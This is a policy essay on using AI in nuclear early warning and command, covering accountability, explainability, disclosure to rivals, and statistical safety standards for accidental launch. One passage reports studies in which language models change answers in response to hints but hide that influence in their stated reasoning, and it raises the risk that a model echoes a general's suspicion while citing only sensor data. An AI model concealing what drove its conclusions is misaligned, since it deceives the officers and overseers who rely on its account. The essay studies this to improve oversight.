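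Some philosophers deny that even this leaves a responsibility gap. Schulzke, in *Autonomous weapons and distributed responsibility*, replies to Sparrow that the military chain of command already distributes responsibility. Kiener, in *AI and Responsibility*, argues that there is too much responsibility rather than too little. On Kiener's account, people are morally answerable for a harm if they helped cause it and had an obligation to guard against it, even if they did nothing wrong.

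Kiener's main example is a truck driver who kills a child through sheer bad luck. The driver deserves no blame but owes the parents an explanation, and walking away would be callous. Similarly, the engineers, testers, regulators and users of a self-driving car all owe an explanation after a crash they helped cause. Some may have a stronger obligation than others, but no one is excused just because many other people were involved.

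Everyone in the table would therefore owe an explanation for the false alert, even if they had all been careful. This is a weaker responsibility than the one Matthias and Sparrow were looking for, since owing an explanation does not mean that someone deserves blame or punishment. It is still useful because a state needs those explanations to find and correct the fault. But secrecy laws would probably prevent engineers and officers from explaining themselves to outsiders, including the people in the rival state whom the alert endangered.

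### Blame for the nearest operator

The opposite danger is that people will blame someone too easily. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, argues that the operator of a highly automated system can absorb the blame for its failures and so protect the technology, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash and protects the driver.

Elish applies the idea to the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. A relief valve stuck open and cooling water drained away. Operators had no direct display of the water level, and the readings they relied on suggested there was too much water, so they shut off the emergency pumps, which made the accident much worse. The accident began while workers were trying to unclog a pipe. Managers had known about problems with that pipe for weeks but had kept the reactor running.

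Early headlines blamed the accident on human error. A presidential commission later found systemic problems, but it also wrote that "except for human failures" the accident would have been minor.

The duty crew could easily take the blame for the false alert in the same way. Investigators would find the crew's names on the high-confidence report and perhaps a three-minute recording in which no one questioned the score. The approval of the untested update would be in a separate procurement file. The crew did make a mistake, as the operators at Three Mile Island did. But if the investigators stopped there, the faulty update would stay in service and could mislead the next crew.

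The European Leadership Network's proposed pledge on overreliance could have this effect. Even an operator who is right can get into trouble. Stanislav Petrov said his superiors reprimanded him after the 1983 false alarm for not keeping the logbook properly.

### Why punishment would come too late

If a false warning led to nuclear war, punishment could do little. The people responsible might be dead, along with many of the witnesses and judges, and no payment could make up for the loss of a city. The threat of punishment would also deter little during the crisis, because leaders who believe warheads will arrive in minutes are unlikely to think about a trial. Fear of punishment might even make errors more likely by encouraging officers to hide near misses that could have revealed a fault.

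Punishment makes more sense after a false alert that people caught in time. A state could dismiss the officer who certified untested software, which might make the next officer more careful. Officials who buy, test and approve a system have months to think about the consequences, while a duty crew has minutes, so duties that apply before an alarm can do more good than penalties for what people do during one.

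### Duties before the alarm

One named person should sign off on, and be responsible for, putting each system into service. In the false-alert case, an officer signed after reading only a summary. A better form would require the officer to list known faults and untested changes, so that no one could approve the update without acknowledging that it was untested.

According to *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026), Australian defense policy requires an identifiable "Accountable Officer" for each function that uses AI and does not allow accountability to pass to a technology. Australia has no nuclear weapons, but a nuclear-armed state could adopt the same rule for an AI warning tool.

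The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons requires senior officials to approve certain systems before development and again before use, but it may not cover a warning tool. The Washington Examiner's *Trump says humans control the bomb. The code doesn't know that yet* (2026) reports that the update President Trump ordered in June must make AI respect "operational authorities and the chain of command". That requirement would not necessarily make any one official responsible for a warning tool.

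To investigate the false alert, officials would need records of the software version, the data it received, the score it gave and what each person told the next. Devitt notes that Australia requires an auditable trail of decisions about its weapons. In the United States, neither the Pentagon's traceability principle nor the practice of recording decisions at emergency conferences clearly requires anyone to preserve what the software showed the crew.

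**Authority to halt deployment.** The tester and the certifying officer both had reason to doubt the system while there was still plenty of time to act. The Pentagon's governability principle covers switching off a system that behaves in unintended ways, but it does not give a tester the right to block a system's deployment.

Congress has taken up part of this problem in the fiscal 2026 defense authorization act. According to LawAI, a legal research group, the act's notable provisions include a policy on waivers for autonomous weapons and a framework for assessing AI models. A stronger rule would let a tester's objection stop deployment until a senior official overruled it in writing.

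**Legislative reporting.** Malik and colleagues propose that governments notify a legislative committee within 72 hours of authorizing the use of an autonomous cyber weapon. Committee members could then question the technical reviewers in closed session. They reason that officials can easily write a misleading summary but would find it harder to keep up a false account under questioning, though they acknowledge that they know of no direct test of this. For a nuclear warning tool, the government would need to report each deployment and major update, because a report after an alarm could come too late.

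Malik and colleagues examined oversight bodies in Australia, France, Germany, India, the United Kingdom and the United States, and concluded that at most one could receive such a notice under current law. The laws that give these bodies access to secrets often exclude particular ongoing operations. The study concerns cyber weapons, so it does not establish what a defense committee could learn about a nuclear program.

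Section 1638, on AI and nuclear safeguards, requires no report to Congress. Two U.S. Senate bills would add oversight of military AI. The *SAM AI Bill* (2026) counts nuclear command among "high-consequence" uses. The *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Defense Act of 2026* would create planning and oversight processes for autonomous weapons and AI, while also making it Pentagon policy to use both as much as practicable.

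The Government Accountability Office, which audits the executive branch for Congress, has reviewed American nuclear command programs. The Pentagon's director of operational test and evaluation assesses major systems independently of the offices that buy them and also reports to Congress. In May 2025 the defense secretary cut the testing office's staff by about half. Neither office alone can stop the Pentagon from using a system.

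### Consent given in advance

These duties leave the final decision to people during the crisis. Devitt proposes that commanders have an "advance control directive" in case events move too fast for anyone to follow or the system is out of contact. It is modeled on the documents in which patients state which treatments they would refuse if they could no longer decide for themselves.

The commander would first work through many simulated scenarios with lawyers, engineers and other experts, slowing down events that would be too fast to follow in reality. The commander would then sign a directive stating which missions the system may carry out and under what conditions, what risks the commander accepts, and how responsibility is divided between the manufacturer and the commander. The system would keep records for later review.

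This resembles how armed forces already delegate. A later work with the same main title, *Meaningful Human Command* (2026), argues that militaries assign responsibility through command rather than constant control, so a commander who has come to trust a system can delegate to it within defined limits.

Devitt's examples include torpedoes, robots that look for trapped miners, and software that counters cyberattacks. The chapter does not discuss nuclear weapons or endorse any particular use.

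Nuclear-armed states have long given military officers some orders in advance. Each new British prime minister writes letters telling the commanders of missile submarines what to do if an attack has destroyed the government. In the 1950s President Eisenhower authorized certain American commanders to use nuclear weapons if an attack left no time to reach him. In both arrangements, an officer would still have to judge whether the situation was the one the leader had in mind, and giving such orders to a machine instead would remove that judgment.

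Experience in medicine gives reason to doubt that a directive written in advance could replace a human decision made during a crisis. Devitt cites extensive evidence that advance care directives often fail to improve the outcomes that matter, because patients' conditions change quickly and no conversation can cover every possibility. A nuclear crisis would be at least as hard to foresee. Devitt answers that autonomous systems, unlike people, can be limited to a few functions that planners understand well. But whether to use a nuclear weapon depends on the political situation at the time, including who attacked, why, and whether the war could still be stopped.

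The comparison with medicine also fails on consent. Patients accept risks to their own bodies and can change their minds while they are still competent. A leader who signed a nuclear directive would be accepting risks for millions of other people, and might be dead or out of contact when the machine acted on it.

Consent must also be informed. Devitt argues that commanders who receive only part of the relevant information cannot be morally responsible for what they authorize. In the false-alert case, the head of government did not know that software had produced the assessment. If a directive had ordered an automatic alert whenever confidence passed 90 percent, the same false alert would have happened sooner. The rehearsals might have revealed the problem with debris, but the state could hold rehearsals without automating the alert.

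A directive signed in advance could therefore make clear who had authorized a nuclear launch, but it would not be enough to justify one. In the United States, it would probably also conflict with the call for "positive human actions" in section 1638, because no person would act at the time of the launch.

Advance consent is easier to defend for actions that people can undo, such as rerouting messages around a damaged link or turning on another radar. Putting bombers on alert is a harder case because, although a government can call the bombers back, a rival may already have responded.

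## How transparent can AI in a nuclear system be, and to whom?

In the false-alert case from the previous section, almost everyone lacked some information about the warning tool. Operators, domestic overseers, rivals and the public would each use different information, and disclosure to each group carries different risks.

### What an operator can learn from the system

Explainability is the degree to which a person can learn why a system gave a particular output. Engineers can currently provide confidence scores, links to source data, feature attributions and, with language models, the model's stated reasoning. An explanation helps an officer with three minutes to judge an alarm only if it makes the officer more likely to accept correct warnings and reject wrong ones. Officers on duty already have security clearances, so showing them more detail exposes little to outsiders, although an insider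 or a hacker could copy it.

A confidence score is calibrated if it matches how often the system is right. Of all the events scored at 90 percent, about 90 percent should be real. The Brier score, a common measure, is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, with a real event counted as 1 and a false one as 0. Lower scores are better. In the false-alert case, the squared difference would be 0.85 for the 92 percent score and 0.02 for the earlier 15 percent score.

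*ConfidenceBench* (2026) used the Brier score to test how well 15 language models judged their own answers to 200 questions. Two models did better than the human tester, but the most accurate model was not the best calibrated, and several models did worse than a baseline that guesses at random and reports its confidence accordingly. Calibration can also get worse when the task changes. *CALIBER* (2026) describes a training method that improved calibration on unfamiliar types of question but did not fully solve the problem. Since no one can check a warning tool's scores against real nuclear attacks, the display should at least show the crew that the 92 percent comes from simulated ones.

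Links to source data let an officer check an output against the evidence. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, gave 308 people difficult factual questions and answers from a fictional AI assistant. People agreed with wrong answers 78.2 percent of the time when the answers came alone. Adding an explanation raised that to 82.8 percent, while adding links to sources lowered it to 68.2 percent. Yet 189 of the 308 participants never opened a link.

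People check the evidence more often when it is close at hand. *Show me the evidence* (Warren, Shklovski and colleagues, 2026) reports a fact-checking experiment that put the source documents on the same screen as the AI's verdict. Only three of the 208 participants opened none of them. In the group that saw just the verdict and a certainty score, 83 percent opened all the documents, compared with 55 and 57 percent in the two groups that also saw a written explanation. The explanations had no clear effect on how often people followed wrong advice, which they did about 36 percent of the time. Participants had five minutes for each claim, longer than a warning crew has for an alarm. These results favor putting the separate satellite and radar readings on the crew's main screen and suggest that a written explanation might make officers less likely to look at them.

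Feature attributions estimate how much each input contributed to an output. LIME, a popular method, makes many small changes to the input, records how the output changes and fits a simple formula to that one case. Another, SHAP, averages the effect of adding each input to the others in every possible order, so that the contributions add up to the difference between the output and a baseline. If the baseline in the false-alert case were 15 percent, SHAP might attribute 45 of the additional 77 points to the satellite's heat reading and 32 to the radar track. The crew would then know which sensors to check, but not that the alert was false because the heat came from a pipeline and the track from space debris.

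Attributions can also create unjustified trust. *Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert Triage* (2026), a paper on screening cybersecurity alerts, warns that people may trust a model too much because it seems interpretable. Warren and colleagues cite research in which attributions did little to help people judge whether claims were true. In the user study *Is Conversational XAI All You Need?* (2025), people given explanations relied on the system too much, partly because they understood it better and trusted it more.

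### Does stated reasoning show what drove the answer?

Many language models write out a chain of reasoning before they answer. Researchers have tested whether this text is an accurate record of how the model reached its conclusion. They ask a model a multiple-choice question, then ask it again with a hint, such as a remark that the user favors answer B. If the model switches to B, they check whether its reasoning mentions the hint.

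Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, ran this test on 12 open-weight models, using 498 questions and six kinds of hint. In 41,832 runs, hints changed the answer 10,276 times. Models acknowledged the hint in 39.7 to 89.9 percent of those cases, depending on the model. An earlier test by Chen and colleagues, which Young cites, found rates of 25 percent for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39 percent for DeepSeek-R1.

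Models acknowledged hints about the user's opinion only 53.9 percent of the time. This is a particular worry in a command post, where staff might mention to a model that a general already suspects an attack. The model could then agree with the general but cite only the sensor data as its reason.

The models acknowledged hints in about 87.5 percent of their reasoning texts but in only 28.6 percent of their final answers, according to a keyword count. Young interprets the gap as suppression, though a short answer may just leave out most of the reasoning. Either way, an officer who saw only the answer would usually not learn that a hint had influenced it. The exact rates are uncertain, because three ways of classifying the same cases gave overall rates that differed by up to 12.9 percentage points. Newer models may do better, and a hint in an exam question is very different from a satellite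 reading.

Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, asked instead whether a reader can tell which steps of the reasoning mattered. They had small models solve mathematics problems, then restarted each solution 50 times from every step to see how often the model reached the same final answer. In one solution, the model doubted its own work in two almost identical sentences. One had no effect, while the other led it to discover a sign error and raised the probability of the final answer from about 52 to 94 percent. Other language models, asked to pick out the important steps from the text, did better than a simple baseline but missed much of what the reruns revealed. Evaluators could use such reruns to study a decision-support tool before the military adopts it, but a crew could not do so during an alarm.

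Even an inaccurate account of an AI's reasoning might be useful if it helped people spot wrong answers. Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) tested this in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* with five groups of 25 people. Each person judged eight AI answers, half of them wrong, to science and mathematics problems that were too difficult for most participants to solve themselves.

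| What people saw with the answer | Accepted correct answers | Accepted wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% |
| An argument that the answer was right | 74.0% | 58.0% |
| The model's full reasoning | 75.0% | 54.0% |
| A summary of the reasoning | 66.0% | 51.0% |
| Arguments for and against the answer | 67.7% | 46.9% |

Palod and colleagues conclude that stated reasoning persuades people without informing them, and that only arguments on both sides improve their judgment. The table only partly supports this. People who saw the full reasoning accepted wrong answers about as often as people who saw no explanation, but accepted more correct ones. The advantage of the two-sided explanation is promising, but each group judged wrong answers only about 100 times, so the seven-point gap could be due to chance.

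In the same experiment, participants rated the one-sided argument the most helpful for understanding how the AI had reached its answer, even though a second model had written that argument afterward. A feeling of understanding is therefore poor evidence that an explanation is accurate.

Feedback seems to matter more than explanation in helping people judge whether to trust an AI. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) had people discuss reasoning puzzles with an AI adviser that was always right, always wrong or right half the time. When participants learned the correct answer after each conversation, the reliable adviser persuaded them 67 percent of the time and the unreliable one 21 percent. Without that feedback, the adviser that was always wrong persuaded them 48 percent of the time, compared with 38 percent for the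 one that was always right.

A warning crew learns when an alarm was false but never gets feedback from a real attack. Drills have to provide that feedback, and instructors should reveal the correct answer right after each one. *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026) also recommends making users stop and answer a question such as "Why might this AI recommendation be wrong?" A crew with three minutes might have time for one such question, and a display that already listed the conflicting evidence would make it easier to answer.

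### Records for domestic overseers

Testers, auditors and legislative committees have weeks or months to examine a system, so they can study detailed records of its design, testing and use.

Transparency starts with model documentation. In *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (2019), Mitchell and colleagues proposed a short standard document that describes a model's intended uses, its training and evaluation data, its performance under different conditions and its known limits. A card for the warning tool would have listed the shortage of debris examples in the tool's training data. The card would have to be revised after every software update to remain accurate.

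Test results should report missed attacks and false alarms separately, because a single accuracy figure can hide a change that reduces one and increases the other. The supplier's update in the false-alert case was such a change. Overseers also need to see the tests a system failed, the version each test covered and any written objections from testers.

An official who feared blame might alter the log of an alarm afterward, so engineers can make logs tamper-evident. A program computes a short digital fingerprint, called a hash, of each entry and includes it in the next one. If someone changes an old entry, its hash no longer matches the copy in the following entry. Someone who controlled the whole log could recompute every hash, so an outside body should regularly receive the latest one, which it could store without seeing any of the secret data.

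Such a log can show that nobody changed an entry after the outside body received its fingerprint, but not that the sensor data were correct or that officers recorded everything they said. The full log would also be a valuable target for spies, because it would reveal how the sensors perform and how quickly crews respond.

Classification limits who can read information about AI in a nuclear system. In *Advancing Governance at the Nexus of Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons*, Su, Chernavskikh and Wan (2025) point out that only a small, privileged group has access to nuclear programs, even within governments and armed forces. They expect audits of the data to stay inside each state, with possible exceptions for close partners such as the United Kingdom and the United States, which have shared nuclear information under an agreement since 1958. Because of secrecy within a government,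 an auditor with access to the model may have no access to the satellite data it processes.

Overseers also lack an agreed standard. Participants in the Federation of American Scientists workshop knew of no American guidance or metrics for judging a proposal to add AI to nuclear command, or for comparing it with a non-AI alternative. A committee could therefore receive a complete test report and still have no basis for deciding whether the results are good enough.

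Suppliers also keep secrets, and may treat training data and model weights, the numbers that determine a model's behavior, as commercial property. Palod and colleagues note that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic seem to show users a summary of a model's reasoning rather than the original text. A government can demand fuller access in the contract. It has the most leverage before it buys, because a threat to cancel is less credible once a warning center depends on the product.

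The shortage of qualified reviewers may be harder to fix. US Strategic Command wrote in its 2025 statement to Congress, quoted by Mishra and Reiner, that it needs data scientists with AI expertise "across multiple classifications". Legislative committees are likely to have even fewer such people. The Federation of American Scientists adds that both nuclear command specialists and AI specialists are few in number.

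A few cleared specialists working for the legislature could examine the model, the failed tests and the logs, then give committee members their conclusions in a closed session, so legislators would not need to read the code themselves. This would expose the most sensitive details to a handful of additional people, but that risk is modest compared with the risk of leaving the military to inspect itself.

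### What to tell a rival

A rival state wants to know that a software fault will not start a war, but the information that would reassure it most could also help it defeat the system. If the rival knew which signals a warning model relied on, it might disguise a launch as something harmless or create a false alarm. The Federation of American Scientists notes that changes too small for people to notice can fool AI systems. With a copy of the model, a rival could try thousands of disguises on its own computers without anyone finding out.

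Silence is also risky. Workshop participants feared that states would assume the worst, for example that an adversary had connected its early-warning system to an automatic launch. They also reported that China and the United States each assume the other is pursuing nuclear uses of AI to their detriment. A government that believes this may raise its alert level or automate faster, which would seem to confirm the other side's fears.

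The choice is easier if one separates the kinds of information a state could disclose.

| Information | Example | Value as reassurance | What it could expose | Could a state share it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy | No AI system may order a launch or send a launch command | Low to moderate; the statement is general | Almost nothing | Yes, publicly |
| Procedure | A person compares separate satellite and radar readings before an alarm goes to senior leaders | Moderate; it describes an actual safeguard | The steps an enemy might try to delay or disrupt | Yes, in outline, without times, places or thresholds |
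| Test method | Testers simulate debris, sunlight and false signals, and repeat the tests after each update | Moderate to high among technical experts | Gaps in the tests, if the list is too detailed | Yes, for general methods |
| Test results | The tool missed a certain share of simulated launches in heavy cloud | High | The conditions in which an attack might succeed | Not in detail |
| Code, weights and training data | A working copy of the warning model | Potentially high, but difficult to interpret | A means of rehearsing deception | No |

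Test methods are the most promising of these, because a state can describe how it looks for failures without revealing which ones it found. Su and colleagues suggest that like-minded states begin with common standards for testing and red teaming. Later, states could exchange test results for advanced AI models. Exchanging results seems reasonable for a commercial language model that several armed forces might use, since all of them would benefit from learning about its faults, but it would be dangerous for a model that only one country uses to detect attacks.

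Policy and outline procedures would also suit the voluntary reports that the UN General Assembly requested in resolution 80/23. Verifying these disclosures would be harder than making them. An unverified description can still be useful, because it gives a rival specific questions to ask and makes a later contradiction easier to notice.

### Does ambiguity support deterrence?

Some strategists would object to disclosing even this much, because deterrence depends partly on an enemy's uncertainty about how a state would respond. In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), the economist Thomas Schelling wrote of "the threat that leaves something to chance", by which he meant that a state can deter an enemy by creating a risk that neither side fully controls. If the United States announced that every AI-assisted warning had to pass several human checks, it would give up some of its deliberate vagueness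 about retaliation, and an enemy might conclude that a fast enough attack could succeed. Specialists at the Federation of American Scientists workshop thought that China also sees value in keeping an adversary uncertain.

Ambiguity about a government's intentions differs from ambiguity about its safeguards. A rival that is unsure whether, when or how the government would choose to use nuclear weapons can protect itself by behaving cautiously. But caution does not protect it from a launch caused by a software fault, so doubts about safeguards give it less reason for restraint and more reason to prepare to strike first.

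The United States has previously disclosed a nuclear safeguard while keeping its details secret. In December 1962 John McNaughton, the Pentagon's general counsel, publicly described the electronic locks that the United States was adding to some of its nuclear weapons, partly in the hope that the Soviet Union would adopt something similar. The codes and designs stayed secret, and the announcement did not reveal when an American president would use the weapons.

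The distinction is less clear for early warning. A rule that two kinds of sensor must confirm an attack is a safeguard, but an enemy who knows the rule also knows that blinding one kind might delay retaliation. A country with a small, vulnerable arsenal might therefore reasonably disclose less about its warning procedures than one with submarines that can retaliate days later. It could still promise that no machine can launch its weapons without revealing how fast it would respond. A leader who wants nuclear threats to look automatic would refuse even this, but would be accepting a greater danger of war by mistake.

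### What the public can know

Anything a government publishes also reaches its rivals, so it cannot safely give the public operational details that it needs to keep from them. It can still tell citizens whether AI has a role in early warning or decision support, what the AI is forbidden to do, which official is responsible and which independent body has examined the system. Voters could then object to the use of AI before an accident, but they would have to rely on the independent body to judge whether a particular model was safe.

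Governments could also publish, after a delay, the number of serious false alarms. The United States did something similar after the false alarms of 1979 and 1980, when Senators Gary Hart and Barry Goldwater published a report on failures in the warning system, including how often officers had convened conferences to assess possible attacks. Similar figures could show whether false alarms became more common after a new AI system entered service. A fall in the number would be harder to interpret, because software that wrongly dismissed real launches would also produce fewer alarms.

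## What standards of evidence and safety should an AI-assisted nuclear decision meet?

Real nuclear attacks are so much rarer than sensor errors that even a very accurate warning system could be wrong almost every time it raised an alarm. The real figures are secret or unknown, but suppose that 1 in 100,000 of the events a satellite system examines is an attack, and that the system detects 99 percent of attacks and raises a false alarm for 1 in every 1,000 harmless events. About 99 percent of its alarms would then be false.

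Among 100 million such events, 1,000 would be attacks. The satellites would detect 990 of them and raise about 100,000 false alarms, so only about 1 percent of the alarms an officer saw would come from real attacks.

Suppose that a radar with the same error rates checks each alarm, and that its mistakes are unrelated to the satellites'. It would confirm 980 of the 990 real attacks but only about 100 of the 100,000 false alarms. When both systems report an attack, the chance that the attack is real is therefore 980 in 1,080, or about 91 percent.

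Bayes's rule gives the same result in fewer steps. An alarm is 990 times as likely during an attack (99 percent) as during a harmless event (0.1 percent), so each independent alarm multiplies the odds of attack by 990. The odds rise from 1 in 100,000 to about 1 in 100 after one alarm and about 10 to 1 after two.

The chance of attack after an alarm depends heavily on the odds before it, which no sensor can measure. If a severe crisis raised those odds to 1 in 1,000, one alarm would mean a 50 percent chance of attack and two would mean 99.9 percent. In a calm period with starting odds of 1 in a million, two alarms would mean only about 50 percent.

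An AI program's confidence score also contains an assumption about how common attacks are, even if nobody chose it. If developers trained a program on simulations in which half of the events were attacks, and did not correct for this, it could display 99.9 percent after a single satellite alarm when the true chance of attack was 1 percent. The crew should be able to see what starting rate a score assumes.

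### How much certainty an action requires

Whether 91 percent is enough depends on what a leader would do next. Turning on another radar does little harm, so a 1 percent chance of attack could justify it. Launching missiles before the warheads arrive requires a far higher one.

One way to set the standard is to compare the harm of launching on a false alarm with the harm of waiting during a real attack. If a mistaken launch would be 100 times as bad as waiting during a real attack, a leader should launch only if the odds of a real attack are better than 100 to 1, or about 99 percent. Two independent alarms in the example give odds of only 10 to 1. By this method, a state whose submarines could retaliate later needs a higher standard than one that could lose its whole arsenal in the first strike.

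Time also limits how much evidence anyone can collect. War on the Rocks, an online defense magazine, recounts that the United States adopted a posture of launching under attack in 1979. Planners later worked out that the launch sequence needed at least five of the roughly 30 minutes available, which left at most about 25 to detect the attack, assess it and decide.

The US military already applies different standards of evidence to different kinds of warning. Peter Hayes of the Nautilus Institute, a security research group, describes them in *Analysis of USSTRATCOM Strategic Instruction 534-16* (2026), which examines a 2011 instruction that the military may since have replaced. For regional attacks with short-range missiles, commanders want the fastest possible report and accept more false ones, since troops who take shelter unnecessarily lose little. For an attack on North America, the instruction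 allows "little room for error". According to the instruction, the military can adjust the rate of false reports but never eliminate them.

The same infrared satellites provide both regional and strategic warning. Hayes worries that an error in a regional war could therefore reach the strategic warning system within minutes. A developer who tuned an AI model for regional warning, where false alarms do little harm, would need to retune and retest it before anyone used it to warn of a nuclear attack.

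### Two sensors, one model

Dual phenomenology works because different things cause false alarms in different kinds of sensor. Sunlight reflecting off a cloud can look like a rocket plume to an infrared satellite, but it gives no radar echo. Space debris gives a radar echo but has no plume. Two satellites that view the same area from different angles can locate a missile more precisely, but the same burst of heat could cause a false alarm in both.

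If one AI model processes both the satellite and radar feeds, their errors may no longer be independent. The model might learn to treat a faint radar echo as a missile whenever the satellite detects heat. A gap in the training data could also distort both assessments. The table keeps the figures from the example and changes only how often a satellite error comes with the same radar error.

| Chance that the radar assessment is also wrong when the satellite alarm is false | Chance of a real attack when both report one |
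|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 (independent errors) | 91% |
| 1 in 100 | 50% |
| 1 in 10 | 9% |
| Always | 1% |

A small amount of shared error therefore removes most of the second alarm's value. The officers would see two confirmations in every case and could not tell from the screen which row of the table applied.

In *Experts Indicate Evolving Safeguards for Early Warning Counterstrike Posture* (2026), Richter and Tom note that merging sensor data can reduce the effect of noise in any one sensor, speed up detection and keep the system working if a sensor fails. Dual phenomenology gives up some of these benefits in exchange for a separate check.

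Richter and Tom think China probably lacks a firm requirement for dual phenomenology, although it has the satellites and radars to meet one. They point to technical papers in which Chinese military researchers use machine learning to combine sensor readings into a single assessment, and to strong official interest in reacting quickly. Research papers are weak evidence of what officers would do in a real alarm, and Richter and Tom acknowledge that no outsider can judge this with high confidence.

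One suggestion is that a separate algorithm for each type of sensor would indicate a real safeguard. The algorithms could still share errors if one team trained both on the same simulated attacks, so a state would also need to test how often they fail together. Officers could then see a merged assessment alongside the two separate ones. They would still need direct access to the sensors, because a fault can enter later in the warning system, as it did in the 1979 NORAD false alarm.

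### A cap on the probability of accidental launch

A nuclear command system can be unsafe even when the evidence for a single alarm is good. In *Beyond Human-in-the-Loop*, Saltini and Pan (2024) propose that states agree on a maximum probability of accidental nuclear launch, for example less than 1 in 10,000,000 per year. The limit would apply whether a state used AI, older software or no software, and each state could decide how to meet it.

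The idea comes from the regulation of nuclear power plants. American regulators originally required safety features, such as backup systems, without calculating how likely each kind of accident was. A government study in 1975 began to estimate those probabilities, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission expanded the work after the Three Mile Island accident. By 1986 the commission had set a benchmark that a large release of radioactive material should happen less than once per million years of reactor operation.

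The commission uses a skydiver to explain this approach. A regulator could require that a parachute open above 5,000 feet, without specifying whether the skydiver pulls a cord or a device opens it automatically. Saltini and Pan want a similar rule for nuclear command, because states will use AI in different ways and the technology will change faster than any list of required features.

To estimate the risk, analysts would draw an event tree, a diagram that starts with a fault and branches at each safeguard that might stop it. Suppose an AI system falsely reports a missile threat once every ten years. An automatic check misses 1 in 100 of these false reports, officers miss 1 in 100 of those that get through, and the leader and senior advisers wrongly launch in 1 in 1,000 of the cases that reach them. Multiplying these hypothetical figures gives one accidental launch in 100 million years, a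 tenth of the risk allowed by the proposed cap. Analysts would then add up the risks from every fault that could lead to an accidental launch. If the total exceeded the cap, the state would have to remove the riskiest uses of AI or improve the safeguards.

Saltini and Pan argue that a promise to keep a human in the loop cannot serve as a safety standard. People can still miss a machine's errors, so a government can keep its promise while the risk of an accident rises. The promise therefore gives "a false sense of security". In an event tree, human review is one safeguard among several, and it counts only to the extent that it reduces the risk.

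### What tests can establish

The main difficulty is showing that a system has such a low failure rate. If a system has not failed in *n* independent trials, its true failure rate could still be as high as about 3/*n*. A system with a failure rate of *p* has a (1 − *p*)ⁿ chance of completing all *n* trials without failing. That chance falls to 5 percent when *p* is about 3/*n*, so statisticians can rule out higher rates with 95 percent confidence.

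By this rule, a state would need 30 million years of operation without an accident to show that the yearly risk was below 1 in 10 million. The roughly 80 years since 1945 without an accidental nuclear launch show only that the risk was below about 4 percent a year, assuming it was the same every year.

Saltini and Pan could reply that analysts use event trees because they can't test such rare accidents directly but can test each safeguard separately. About 300 drills without a mistake would show that officers miss fewer than 1 in 100 false threats, and 3,000 would show a rate below 1 in 1,000. A warning crew could realistically complete 300 drills. But analysts also need an error rate for the leader, and no president will complete 3,000 drills.

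**Correlated failures.** Multiplying the rates is valid only if each safeguard's rate is measured on cases that the earlier safeguards missed. Officers may examine a warning less carefully when they know an automatic check has passed it, which is a form of automation bias. If they missed half of the false threats instead of 1 in 100, the estimated risk would rise from 1 in 100 million to 1 in 2 million a year, five times the cap. Testers would therefore need to run their drills using only false threats that get past the automatic check, which are likely to be the most convincing ones.

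A computer could simulate millions of alarms in a few days, but the 3/*n* rule would then bound only the failure rate in simulation. The Soviet software of 1983 might have passed any number of simulated tests that left out sunlight on high clouds. An adversary would also look for conditions that the testers had missed, so the failure rate in a war could be much higher than in peacetime. Each major update to a model also restarts the count of trials, because the earlier ones tested different software.

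No method currently exists to quantify the probability that an AI component will fail, according to *Considerations for Developing Artificial Intelligence Systems in Nuclear Applications* (2024), published by the Canadian Nuclear Safety Commission, the UK Office for Nuclear Regulation and the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission. The paper adds that most AI systems are too complex for testing alone to give significant assurance of safety. It concerns civil uses and sets no requirements, but one of its publishers is the agency whose methods Saltini and Pan want to adopt.

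The regulators recommend building safety into the design of the whole system. Engineers should use the simplest technology that can do the task, limit what an AI component can output, and back that component up with independent systems of a different kind. The regulators also distinguish AI whose output people can check before acting from AI that leaves too little time for checking. In the second case, either the AI must work correctly or something more robust must limit the harm. A warning tool that gives its crew three minutes probably belongs in the second group.

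Saltini and Pan anticipate part of this criticism. They accept that probability estimates handle human error and organizational culture poorly, that regulators kept some prescribed safeguards for this reason, and that states might be unable to quantify the risk with confidence. They think trying would still be worthwhile, because it would show that a promise of human control doesn't provide that confidence either.

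This is a good answer to the view that a human in the loop is enough, but it weakens the case for an agreed numerical limit. A government that said it had met a limit of 1 in 10,000,000 would be claiming a precision that nobody can currently achieve. Rough estimates are more useful for comparing two designs. If an event tree shows that merging the satellite and radar assessments makes an accident about 50 times more likely, that is a reason to keep them apart, even if neither estimate is exact.

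States would also have to agree on what risk is acceptable. If all nine nuclear-armed states exactly met the proposed cap, the chance of an accidental launch over a century would be about 1 in 11,000. The cap is only ten times stricter than the 1986 benchmark for a single reactor, though a nuclear war could kill far more people than any reactor accident. Most of the people at risk live in countries without nuclear weapons and would have no say in setting the cap. Saltini and Pan write that even 1 in 10,000,000 might be too high. They also expect states that feel weaker than their rivals to accept more risk in return for faster decisions.

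The cap covers only one side of the "always/never" requirement. A state could easily meet the cap by making its weapons very slow to launch. Supporters of lower alert levels would welcome that, but military planners would also want a limit on the chance that a genuine order fails.

### Figures the US military already uses

The US military already sets numerical limits on the risk of some kinds of accidental launch. The Department of the Air Force's *Safety Design Criteria for Nuclear Weapons Systems* (2023) requires the chance that a missile's motor ignites by accident to be less than 1 in 10 million over the system's lifetime. For an inadvertent programmed launch of a ground-based missile, the limit is 1 in a trillion. No one could confirm that number by testing missiles, so designers calculate it and rely on separation between parts. For example, the motor cannot ignite without a command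 to arm the ignition system, even if the ignition command arrives.

These limits cover faults in the weapon system. The manual's row for authorization is marked "Not applicable". If a false warning led a president to order a launch, and the crews and missiles worked perfectly, nothing would have exceeded the Air Force's limits. That launch would count as an accident under Saltini and Pan's cap, since their example event tree begins with false threat data and leads to a recommendation to strike.

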